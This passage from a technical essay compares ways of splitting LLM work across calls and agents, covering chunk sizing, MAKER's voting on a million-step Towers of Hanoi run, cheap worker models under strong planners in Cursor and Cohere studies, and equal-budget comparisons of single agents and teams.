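*LEAPS* (2026) found that lengthening the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cut performance by up to 80%. Performance fell much less on recalling a fact from the text than on picking up a pattern or tracking a state through a long series of changes. In state tracking, missing one change is enough to get the final state wrong. Raising the output budget for reasoning from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens could improve results, but raising it further helped little.

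*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that the harm blamed on long contexts comes from competing text within them. In its experiments, a very small model (1.5 billion parameters) had to find the value belonging to a key. Adding 32,000 tokens of neutral text did no harm, but adding sentences in the same format as the evidence did. A single sentence giving a different value for the same key made the loss 9 to 110 times as large. The experiments also cast doubt on masking distractions so that the model can't attend to them, because masking the neutral text lowered accuracy by 46 points compared with no loss of accuracy when it was left visible.

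This fits Tran and Kiela's result that irrelevant sentences alone never made a single agent perform clearly worse than a team. It may also explain part of the *LEAPS* result, since every old value of a changing quantity can be mistaken for the latest one. But finding a value by its key is about the easiest task involving a long text, and neutral filler might do more harm on harder tasks.

It hardly matters which explanation is right for the thousand inspection reports. When a call contains 250 reports, the other 249 are full of statements in the same format about the same kinds of part, and this sort of competing text makes the model less accurate. Sending one report per call avoids the problem. Shortening the input is less clearly helpful for a single long document, because the cuts can remove things the model needs. In *LooGLE v2* (2025), whose tasks depend on connections between distant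 parts of a text, models generally did worse when they received only retrieved passages, and worse still when they received fewer of them.

### How big should a piece be?

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) separates the error in a split job into three parts. Model noise comes from the model's mistakes on individual pieces, task noise from information lost because the pieces depend on each other, and aggregator noise from mistakes in combining the results. Larger pieces increase model noise, while smaller ones tend to increase task and aggregator noise.

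Model noise can grow faster than in proportion to length, and splitting a text reduces mistakes only when it does. If a piece twice as long contained exactly twice as many mistakes, ten pieces would together contain as many mistakes as the whole text.

To see what determines the best piece size, suppose a model is searching a 100,000-token document for facts. It misses one fact in a 10,000-token piece, and the number of misses grows with the square of the piece's length. Each cut between two pieces also loses a quarter of a fact on average. These numbers are invented, but similar ones produce the same pattern.

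| Piece size (tokens) | Facts missed within pieces | Facts lost at cuts | Total |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 24.8 | 25.8 |

The best size here is about 5,000 tokens per piece. If cuts did no harm, as when they fall between separate inspection reports, smaller pieces would be better until repeating the instructions cost more than the added accuracy was worth. The best size would be larger if cuts did more harm.

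Nobody knows these numbers in advance for a real job, so DocETL tries several sizes and compares the results. It tests pieces that are 15% to 75% of the context window and pieces that are 15% to 100% of the average document's length. The first range made sense for windows of 128,000 tokens. With a window of 1 million tokens, even the smallest piece in that range would be 150,000 tokens, longer than most documents, so the second range now matters more.

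DocETL can also reduce the harm from splitting a document by giving each call some of the surrounding text. In the police records, each piece was 12,840 tokens long, and its call also received the previous two pieces in full and summaries of everything earlier. Each call's input was therefore about three times as long as the piece itself. Wu and colleagues' book summariser did something similar, but a call had to wait for the summaries of earlier sections. DocETL first summarises all the pieces independently, so the extra context adds about one call to the critical path instead of one per piece.

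The reduce step also has a best batch size. For the paranormal files, a reduce step that read all the files on one kind of event at once found 298 locations. It found 435 when it read them in batches of 41 and added to a running list after each batch. The smallest batches worked best for collecting distinct names, while medium ones worked best for other tasks. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (2024) likewise advises that smaller isn't always better when dividing tasks in general, and that builders should test what works for the task at hand.

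### A million steps in a row

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that long chains of dependent steps can suit cheap models, provided that every step gets its own call and errors are corrected before they spread. Without these conditions, such chains look like the worst case for cheap models, because small error rates compound.

Their test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier experiments by others, 2025 reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

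The team's system, MAKER, makes one move per call. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt. The prompt omits the rest of the move history, which can run to hundreds of thousands of moves.

For each step, MAKER keeps making calls until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each call is right with probability *p*, that errors are independent, and that there is only one wrong answer to compete with the right one. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and swap the right and wrong votes. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, and it is less likely by a factor of (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*, however long the sequence is. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*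 to 1, and the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

P(perfect run) = [1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*]^(−*s*)

At 99% accuracy, a single vote has odds of 99 to 1 and each further vote of lead multiplies them by 99. For a million steps, this gives:

| Lead required | Odds that a step is right | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 99 to 1 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
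| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | about 96 million to 1 | 99% | 4.1 |

With a lead of 3, the expected number of wrong steps in a million is about one. A lead of 4 reduces that to about 0.01 and takes a third more calls. A job a thousand times longer needs only a slightly larger lead, since a lead of 5 gives a 90% chance of completing a billion steps without an error.

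On the chain of 512 lookups, a model that is 99% accurate on each lookup completes the whole chain 95% of the time if it repeats each lookup until one answer leads by two votes, compared with 60% for a model that is 99.9% accurate and doesn't use voting. The voting takes about two calls per lookup.

Accuracy per call still matters a lot. If each call is right 90% of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by 8 votes gives a 98% chance of completing a million steps without an error, and takes about ten votes per step. At 60% accuracy, even a 91% chance requires a lead of 40 and about 200 votes per step. If accuracy is below 50% and there is only one rival answer, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

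Giving each call only one step makes it easier for calls to agree in a vote, because two calls that each take many steps can vote for the same answer only if every step matches. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, giving each call *m* steps multiplies the cost by roughly 1 / *p*^(*m* − 1), where *p* is the accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy, the cost is 2.7 times as high with 100 steps per call and about 23,000 times as high with 1,000. The model leaves out the cost of resending the instructions with every call, which makes longer runs look worse than they are, but it also assumes that accuracy doesn't fall as a call gets longer, which makes them look better.

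### What happened in the run

The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and required a lead of 3. They had measured error rates on a sample of moves and aimed for a 95% chance of success. With a lead of 3, that requires each call to be right at least 99.6% of the time. MAKER then got all 1,048,575 moves right.

MAKER also discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, and made another call instead of trying to repair it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model listed three moves as legal where the strategy allows only one, and two of them were for a disk that lay under another disk. It then went in circles until it reached the token limit, which was 2,048 at the time.

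Long answers were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate. Discarding them mainly helped on steps where several calls made the same mistake. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong considerably more often when the team allowed long answers and repaired bad formatting.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong answers the team published for it, the model mistook the first disk in a peg's list, which was the bottom disk, for the top one, and put disk 13 on disk 14 while ten smaller disks lay on top. The right answer eventually won, but if most calls make the same mistake on a step, voting will select the wrong answer. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes to make this less likely.

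If each call reads 600 tokens and writes 400, the run would cost about $830 at current list prices, using 3.2 million calls to Haiku 5.5. A single pass with Fable 5.2, without voting, would cost about $22,000. The Haiku estimate assumes that the model is at least as accurate on these moves as GPT-4.1 mini was, which seems likely but would need testing.

But small calls don't make such a chain fast. The votes on one step can run in parallel, but each step starts from the position the previous step produced. At two seconds per step, a million steps take about 23 days.

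### The puzzle came already divided

One objection is that the Towers of Hanoi is an unusually convenient task. The way to break it into steps is well known, and the prompt included the strategy, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and, on the turns in between, make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. A strong model could also write a short program that prints all the moves, using about a cent's worth of tokens or less.

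Meyerson and colleagues reply that printing the moves serves only to test execution, which means carrying out a solution without a slip. Their experiment deliberately leaves out insight, which they define as working out how to solve the problem. They add that the strategy in the prompt is the one models most often suggest when they aren't given one.

The researchers also tried having models divide the problems themselves. In a small experiment on multiplication, some calls split a problem into two simpler ones and proposed how to combine the results, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each part. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but school textbooks already teach how to break up a long multiplication, so the result is weak evidence about problems that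 nobody has yet found a way to divide. The researchers say the central question is whether there are important problems that can't be divided like this, or whose division is too hard to find.

I think the puzzle is convenient in a second way, which the reply doesn't address. The positions of the 20 disks and the last move are all a fresh call needs to choose the next move, and they fit in a few lines. After three hours of debugging, it's much harder to write down everything the next step needs, because nobody knows yet which earlier observations will matter. MAKER's results should carry over best to long procedures where a short record, such as a checklist, a ledger or a form that passes through many stages, contains everything the next step needs.

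### The argument for small models

Small calls make it possible, though not necessary, to use small models. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) note that a typical agent sends all its requests to one large general model, although most are fairly simple. They argue that small models should handle the simple requests, and outline a procedure for switching existing agents to small models. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, takes the same position. Agents spend much of their time calling tools, filling in structured outputs and following fixed workflows. In this work, according to the survey, the bottleneck is more often coordination and data transfer than the model's knowledge.

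The price argument has become stronger since those papers came out. For the price of one call to Fable 5.2, a builder can now buy 80 calls of the same length to Haiku 5.5. By MAKER's formula, a model that is right only 60% of the time would reach 99.8% accuracy with 80 votes. In practice it would rarely get there, because a model that averages 60% usually gets some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, and voting can't fix answers that are consistently wrong.

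The model with the lowest price per token isn't always the cheapest for the whole job, either. Meyerson and colleagues estimated what it would cost to solve the full puzzle with several of OpenAI's models, and GPT-4.1 mini was by far the cheapest. It needed fewer votes than GPT-4.1 nano, which had the lowest price per token, and cost less per call than o3-mini, a reasoning model that made the fewest errors. A builder who can tell which answers are right can make the same estimate from a few thousand sample steps.

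Supporters of small models still reserve large ones for some requests. The survey lists reasoning that connects several facts, judgements where safety is at stake, and conclusions drawn from a lot of material at once. An agent that runs mostly on small models therefore needs to recognise these requests before a small model gets them wrong.

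## The case for a strong planner with cheap workers

A builder who doesn't want to rely on a small model to recognise hard requests can start every job with the strong model. The strong model divides the job and makes the decisions that affect several parts, and cheap models do the rest.

Wilson Lin works at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, he argues that few moments in a large task need one of the most capable models. He includes the initial division of the work, the design decisions and some of the trade-offs. Once a strong planner has turned a vague goal into detailed instructions, he says, cheaper models only have to follow them.

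The savings can be large if planning takes few tokens. Suppose the planner uses 10% of the tokens and the workers 90%, and a strong token costs 80 times as much as a cheap one, as with Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5. Switching the workers to the cheap model then reduces the bill to

0.10 + 0.90 ÷ 80 ≈ 11%

of what it would be with the strong model in both roles. If the cheap workers need five times as many tokens, because they make more mistakes, the bill is still only 16%. In the first case nine tenths of the remaining money goes on planning, so an even cheaper worker model would save almost nothing more.

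### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

In July 2026 Cursor reported a test of this idea on a large project. Its agents had to write a new version of SQLite, a widely used database engine, in the programming language Rust. They had the 835-page manual but no source code, tests, copy of the program or internet access.

In Cursor's swarm, planners keep splitting a goal until each piece is small enough for a worker. Workers write all the code and do no planning. Lin suspects that this division helps more by keeping contexts short than by letting agents work in parallel. A single agent has to hold the overall goal in its context while it works on details, and over a long job it tends to neglect one or the other. Separating the roles keeps code from filling a planner's context and lets a worker use all of its context for one narrow piece.

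Cursor graded the results with sqllogictest, a suite from the SQLite project with millions of queries and their correct answers. Nobody told the agents that the suite existed, and Cursor's staff reviewed the code afterwards for cheating. After four hours, the four configurations passed between 73% and 85% of the suite. All four later reached 100%, at very different costs:

| Planner | Workers | Cost |
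| --- | --- | ---: |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

The two middle figures come from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. In the cheapest run, planning cost about $928 and all the workers together cost $411. In the GPT-5.5 run, planning cost about $1,192, not much more, but the workers cost $9,373.

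### How much did the cheap workers save?

Cursor sells Composer 2.5, the cheap worker model in both mixed runs. It also has an interest in Grok 4.5, which Lin calls "our cost-efficient frontier model". The only configuration that used neither model was the most expensive.

That configuration used one model in both roles, but so did the second cheapest, which used Grok 4.5 and cost less than Fable 5 with Composer workers. A builder can therefore keep costs low without mixing models if a moderately priced model is good enough for the whole job.

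The cheapest and the most expensive run also differ in both planner and workers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of cheap workers. The Decoder attributes the gap in worker costs almost entirely to prices, but the token counts in the same article don't fit that explanation. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens, and the Opus and Composer run used only 2.6 billion. If workers accounted for a similar share of the tokens in both runs, the GPT-5.5 workers used nearly six times as many tokens, at about four times the price per token. GPT-5.5 may use more tokens as a worker, or its plans may have created more work. The difference in token use may also be due to chance, since Lin reports one result per configuration.

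A fairer test would keep the planner and change only the workers. Cursor came closest when it ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each as both planner and worker. Opus 4.8 alone cost $5,153, about four times as much as the mixed run it planned, and Fable 5 alone cost $20,057, about nine times as much as its mixed run. But Cursor graded the single-model runs only informally, and Lin draws no conclusions about their quality. Cursor hasn't yet run every combination of planner and worker.

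The two mixed runs allow a comparison of planners. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so many fewer tokens that its planning cost slightly less. Its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's, though, and the whole run cost two thirds more. Perhaps shorter plans left more for the workers to figure out. One pair of runs can't establish that, but the result is a reason to look at the total cost before trying to save on planning.

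### The harness around the workers

Cursor also ran the same models in an older version of its harness, and those runs had passed only 11% to 77% of the suite by the four-hour mark. The old run with Grok 4.5 made 68,000 commits (saved changes to the code) in its first two hours, about 70 times the pace of the new version, but most of this effort seems to have been wasted. The agents ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which one agent's change clashes with another's, and Cursor paused the run before the four-hour mark. The new version had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours.

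These were the clashing decisions that Yan had warned about, on a much larger scale. Planners in the old run had built three separate SQL packages without knowing of each other's work. In the new harness, planners make the design decisions themselves and must make sure that no two branches of the plan decide the same question. Agents record decisions in shared documents, and code that relies on a decision carries a reference to it, which the compiler checks. When two workers' changes conflict, a neutral agent merges them, because the workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. Cursor also added several kinds of reviewer.

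Cursor made all these changes together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed, but their combined effect was large. With Fable 5 and Composer, the old harness also passed the whole suite eventually, but with 64,305 lines of code for the database engine, compared with 9,908 for the new one. Even if cheap workers only have to follow instructions, this experiment used a lot of machinery to keep those instructions consistent.

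### Cheap explorers and cheap coders

In October 2026, a team from the AI company Cohere published a more controlled study with a less favourable result for cheap coders. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) mainly used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program's documentation and can run the program but can't read its code. The agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way, and hidden tests score the result.

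A lead agent could assign work to other agents, each of which saw only its own assignment. The team used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol, the strongest, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Luna, the weakest, costs $0.20 and $1.20. Depending on the prompt, the lead was to delegate only exploration and planning, only coding, only testing, or all three. The table shows averages over three runs in which Sol was the lead and kept working while its workers ran. Scores are out of 100, and costs are per task.

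| Work given to workers | Score, Sol workers | Cost | Score, Luna workers | Cost |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| None (Sol alone) | 57.7 | $0.38 | | |
| Exploring and planning | 63.6 | $1.24 | 60.5 | $0.50 |
| Writing code | 59.3 | $0.84 | 56.3 | $0.45 |
| Testing | 59.1 | $1.15 | 58.1 | $0.48 |
| All three | 63.2 | $2.55 | 58.1 | $0.72 |

With Sol as the lead, Luna workers that explored raised the score by 2.8 points, which is 47.5% of the gain from Sol workers for 13.9% of the added cost. Luna workers that wrote code lowered the score by 1.4 points compared with Sol working alone, and cost seven cents more. The drop is small, but it also appeared when the lead waited for its workers to finish. But with Terra as the lead, Luna workers that wrote code raised the score by about a point.

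Samway and colleagues conclude that cheap models are worth using as planners but not as implementers. Their results could also mean that how much a task benefits from help matters more than whether it suits a cheap model. Replacing Sol workers with Luna workers lowered the score by 3.1 points in exploration and 3.0 points in coding, so Luna was about equally inferior at both. But Sol explorers had added 5.9 points and Sol coders only 1.6, so only exploration still showed a gain with Luna.

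The study also estimates that a dollar spent on Luna explorers buys about 13 times as much improvement as a dollar spent on Sol explorers. That figure comes from the runs in which the lead waited, where Luna explorers added only about two cents to each task. Dividing by so small an amount makes the ratio unstable. In the runs in the table, the advantage is about 3.4 times, which is still substantial.

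The most cost-effective change in the study was telling a single Sol agent, with no workers, to plan first, then write the code and then test it. This raised its score from 52.1 to 57.7 and cost 14 cents more per task. Adding Sol explorers as well raised the score by about the same amount again, for another 86 cents per task.

The choice of lead mattered more than the choice of workers. With Luna explorers in every case, teams scored 42.5 under a Luna lead, 51.6 under Terra and 60.5 under Sol. The Terra team scored lower than Sol working alone but cost about half as much.

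The researchers also varied the number of Luna workers from two to sixteen. Adding explorers kept helping. In a single run, a Sol lead with sixteen explorers came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. Each explorer ran the original program about seven times regardless of team size, so larger teams brought back more facts about it. Adding coders stopped helping beyond four. Extra coders only split the same plan into smaller pieces, and Luna's share of the code changes rose from 54% to 85%. Sol's checking didn't increase to match. After the last report came in, Sol ran the original program five or six times, whether it was combining two modules or sixteen.

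### Why the two results differ

Cursor's cheap workers wrote a whole database, while Cohere's made the result worse when they wrote code. Part of the apparent conflict comes from different uses of the word "planning". When Cohere says that workers plan, it mostly means that they investigate. Cohere prompts the lead to treat these workers as investigators who don't edit files, and to turn their reports into one plan itself. At Cursor, planning means dividing the job and making design decisions. The strong model made the main decisions in both systems, so the studies differ only on who can write the code.

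They also combined the code differently. Cohere's lead had to fit the pieces together and fix any mismatches itself, and an average run with Luna coders took three and a half minutes. Cursor's work took more than four hours and included merge agents, reviewers and compiler checks. Bad code from a cheap worker plausibly had many more chances to get fixed there, but neither study tested this by giving the same workers more or less checking.

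The size of the job probably matters as well. Sol could finish an average ProgramBench task alone in two and a half minutes, and the GPT-5.6 models usually put the whole program in one file. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that the lead can still keep all of such a task in context. Splitting up the coding can then cause conflicts, and there is no crowded context to relieve. The SQLite runs used billions of tokens, far more than any context window holds, so the work had to be split.

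It may also matter how much of the plan a builder starts with. In ProgramBench, an agent has to discover much of what the program does by running it, which explains why explorers were so useful. The Cohere team also tried 16 tasks from Commit0, where agents rebuild Python libraries and receive the file layout, empty functions to fill in and all the tests. With this plan supplied, delegating the code was the best single-stage choice in eight of ten settings. The team treats this result as only directional because it ran each configuration once and Sol already had a perfect score on 12 of the 16 tasks. Still, the direction is what one would expect, and SQLite's long manual makes Cursor's task more like Commit0 in this respect.

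The explanation with the best numerical support is that Cursor's cheap workers were stronger than Cohere's. Cohere's worker model, Luna, scored 37.4 on ProgramBench when working alone, compared with 57.7 for its lead model, Sol. Cursor's worker model, Composer 2.5, costs only $0.50 and $2.50 per million tokens, but The Decoder reports that it performs at about the level of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on benchmarks. This difference might account for most of the disagreement. Running Luna in Cursor's harness, or Composer in Cohere's, would help test this.

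Cursor's test was also less sensitive than Cohere's to harm from cheap workers. All its configurations ended at 100%, so the final scores could not show any remaining difference in quality, such as code that is harder to maintain. Cohere's scores were around 60, which left room for them to rise or fall.

For now, the evidence for using cheap workers is stronger for gathering information than for writing code. A builder who wants cheap workers to write code should first test how well the model writes that kind of code by itself. Instructions don't always make up for a weak model, as Cognition found when small models misread slightly ambiguous descriptions of an edit.

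### A lead that sends out searchers

This design had an early success in web research, which consists largely of gathering information. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 and subagents running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. The lead makes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five subagents at once. Each searches in its own context, often with several tools in parallel, and returns a condensed report. The lead reads the reports and decides whether to start more subagents. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims to their sources.

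On Anthropic's own test, this system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. In one example, the task was to identify the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The lead divided the task among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Running subagents and tools in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

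The company doesn't give the scores behind the 90.2%, and the single-agent and multi-agent systems didn't have equal token budgets. It says its single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in results, so a good part of the gain may come from reading more.

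Detailed instructions mattered here too. When the lead wrote only a short request to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, and two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Early versions also started 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic responded by adding rules to the lead's prompt. For example, a search for a simple fact uses one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls, while complex research may use more than ten subagents.

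At the time, the company thought most coding tasks were a worse fit because fewer of their parts can run in parallel. The lead agent also waited for every subagent in a batch, so one slow search could delay the whole job.

### A lead that writes a program to make its calls

Anthropic's lead model writes out every assignment in words. That works for ten assignments, but a thousand would require a very long output. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the lead model instead writes a program that makes the calls.

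The system stores the user's whole input as a variable in a Python session. The lead receives only a short opening passage and facts such as the input's length. It writes code to look at parts of the text, split it up, send the pieces to other calls and store the results in more variables. The lead sees only a shortened version of what the code prints, which keeps its context small.

For the thousand inspection reports, the lead might print one report to see the format, then write a short loop that sends each report to a cheap model with the same question. A few more lines of code could count the answers. This is MapReduce, except that a model writes the program after looking at the data.

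In the main tests, GPT-5 was the lead and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the other calls. In another test, GPT-5 could use code but couldn't make further calls.

| Task | Input tokens | GPT-5 alone | With code only | With code and calls |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Questions about a codebase | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Questions across 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
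| Labelling and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Finding pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

On the first two tasks, many inputs were too long for GPT-5's window, and searching them with code accounted for nearly all of the gain. The cheap calls added only three or four points. They added 20 and 14 points on the other two tasks, where the answer depends on nearly every entry and code can't judge what an entry means. This supports using cheap calls for work that needs a little judgement on every item. It doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using the cheap model, because the main comparison has no run with GPT-5 in both roles.

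The system cost more on average than GPT-5 alone on the last two tasks, at $0.43 instead of $0.14 and $0.33 instead of $0.16. A typical run was cheaper than GPT-5 alone, but a few runs in which the system had trouble finding an answer pushed up the average. When an open model, Qwen3-Coder, was the lead, it made thousands of calls for basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its prompt. Their program was slow because it made all its calls one after another. A later version of the design in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) lets the lead send a batch of calls in parallel.

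Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on how a problem is divided, using long reasoning problems made of linked smaller ones. The newer GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone, 50.6% with this system, and 65.6% with the system plus hints on how to divide them. Even a strong lead can divide a problem so badly that it would do better working alone. On the mathematics problems, using the system without hints reduced the share solved from 26% to under 6%, and adding hints raised it to 32%.

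### Training the coordinator

The leads described so far learned how to delegate from prompts, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained one to do it. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, argues that an agent that makes its tool calls one at a time becomes unacceptably slow as tasks grow. Cursor based Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, according to Cursor's founder Michael Truell.

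Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the choices that led to good scores. One action the model can choose is to start another agent, so it learns when and how to divide the work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), which compares such systems, found no other company that had disclosed training its coordinator this way.

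A coordinator might learn to start many agents that contribute nothing. To discourage this, Moonshot's method counts critical steps, which are roughly those on the longest chain of dependent steps. Ten agents that each take 20 steps at the same time add 20 critical steps. If one agent takes 200 steps while the other nine do almost nothing, the group adds 200. The coordinator gets credit only when dividing the work shortens the chain.

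Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, which the company says makes a job up to 4.5 times as fast as with a single agent. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* raises the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6. It still claims at most a 4.5-fold reduction in time, and only for large searches, which are among the easiest jobs to divide. These are the company's own best-case figures for speed, so they don't show whether a trained coordinator gets better answers or costs less than one that only has a good prompt.

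## Whether dividing the work wins at the same cost

Anthropic's research system used several times as many tokens as the single agent it beat, so its margin doesn't show how much dividing the work helped. Cohere's scores for teams of equally strong agents have the same problem, since those teams cost two to seven times as much as one agent.

Leins and colleagues distinguish two fair ways to compare designs. A researcher can give each design the same budget and see which is more accurate, or let each run normally, record what it spends, and ask whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra cost.

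The two methods can give different answers. Suppose one call solves 60% of problems with 1,000 tokens, and a team solves 64% with 3,000. The extra four points may well justify the extra 2,000 tokens. But if a single call solves 66% when it reasons for 3,000 tokens, the builder should use longer reasoning instead of a team. If the single call stops after 1,000 tokens even when allowed more, a team may be one of the few ways to raise accuracy by spending more.

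### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela also tested their theorem's prediction that an ideal single agent does at least as well as a team. They used two sets of questions about the world, FRAMES and the harder MuSiQue, and gave the models no tools. Each MuSiQue question they chose requires four facts, each leading to the next. An example would be which river runs through the birthplace of the founder of the company that built a certain bridge.

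They capped the thinking tokens per question, which are the tokens a model spends on reasoning, not counting prompts and final answers. A single agent could spend the whole allowance in one call, while a team had to split it among its workers. Tran and Kiela tried five kinds of team:

- **Sequential:** a planner divides the question into steps, and each worker receives the results of the earlier steps.
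- **Subtasks:** workers handle separate parts of the question at the same time.
- **Roles:** two workers answer the whole question, one collects facts and one looks for pitfalls.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and then criticise each other's answers.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over both sets of questions and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

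| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
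| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent leads at every cap except the smallest, where 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. Some of the teams' advantage at that cap also comes from Gemini exceeding it. On FRAMES, a debate between copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64.9% right and the single agent got 36.8%, but the debate used 317 thinking tokens and the single agent used 84, according to Gemini's reported counts.

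At the highest caps, most of the teams almost match the single agent, but they use many more tokens. With a cap of 10,000 tokens on FRAMES, the single Qwen agent stopped after about 1,300 on average and got 26.3% right. The team with roles used about 4,850 tokens and got 27.1%, while the ensemble used about 5,570 and matched the single agent's 26.3%. When each actually used 1,000 to 1,100 tokens, the single agent got 25.0%, the roles team 24.0%, the debate 22.8% and the ensemble 21.0%.

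The single agent is clearly more economical on these questions. It rarely used 5,000 tokens, so how well it would perform with that many is less clear.

The main exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate beat the ordinary single agent by 3 to 10 points at every token cap. When Tran and Kiela prompted the single agent to consider several interpretations of the question before answering, the gap closed at a cap of 2,000 tokens and narrowed at most others. Debate may therefore help partly by making Gemini think for longer, which a better prompt can also do.

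The models' reasoning offers some clues to why teams lose. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 MuSiQue questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the reverse happened on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities per question as the single agent. That helped it find some answers the single agent missed, but it also strayed from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the team wrote down the right answer while reasoning but didn't give it as its final answer.

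These questions suit a single agent because they are short and each step depends on the one before. Unlike a thousand inspection reports, they don't contain a large body of material to divide among workers. However, leaving prompts out of the budget slightly favours teams, because every worker has to read the question again and that reading isn't counted.

### When a single agent is already good

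Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with equal computing budgets in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. They kept the prompts and tools the same and varied only the models and how the agents worked together. They tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with independent workers, workers under a lead, peers that exchange messages, and a hybrid of the last two.

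A preprint of the work, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), concludes that coordination helps when it fits the structure of the task and does harm when it doesn't. According to The Decoder, teams tended to struggle on tasks where each step changes the conditions for later steps, because context gets lost between agents. If one agent moves a file or spends part of a shared budget, the others need to know before they act. Agents that each read a different company's accounts don't have this problem.

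According to The Decoder, jobs that need many tools suffered most because each agent's share of the tokens was too small for complicated tool use. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two coding models did worse together than one did alone.

The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did working alone. According to The Decoder's account of the preprint, extra agents brought little benefit or did harm when the single agent's success rate was above about 45%.

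Simple arithmetic shows why there might be such a point. Let *p* be the single agent's success rate, *f* the share of its failures that a team fixes, and *s* the share of its successes that a team spoils. Then

change in success rate = *f* × (1 − *p*) − *s* × *p*

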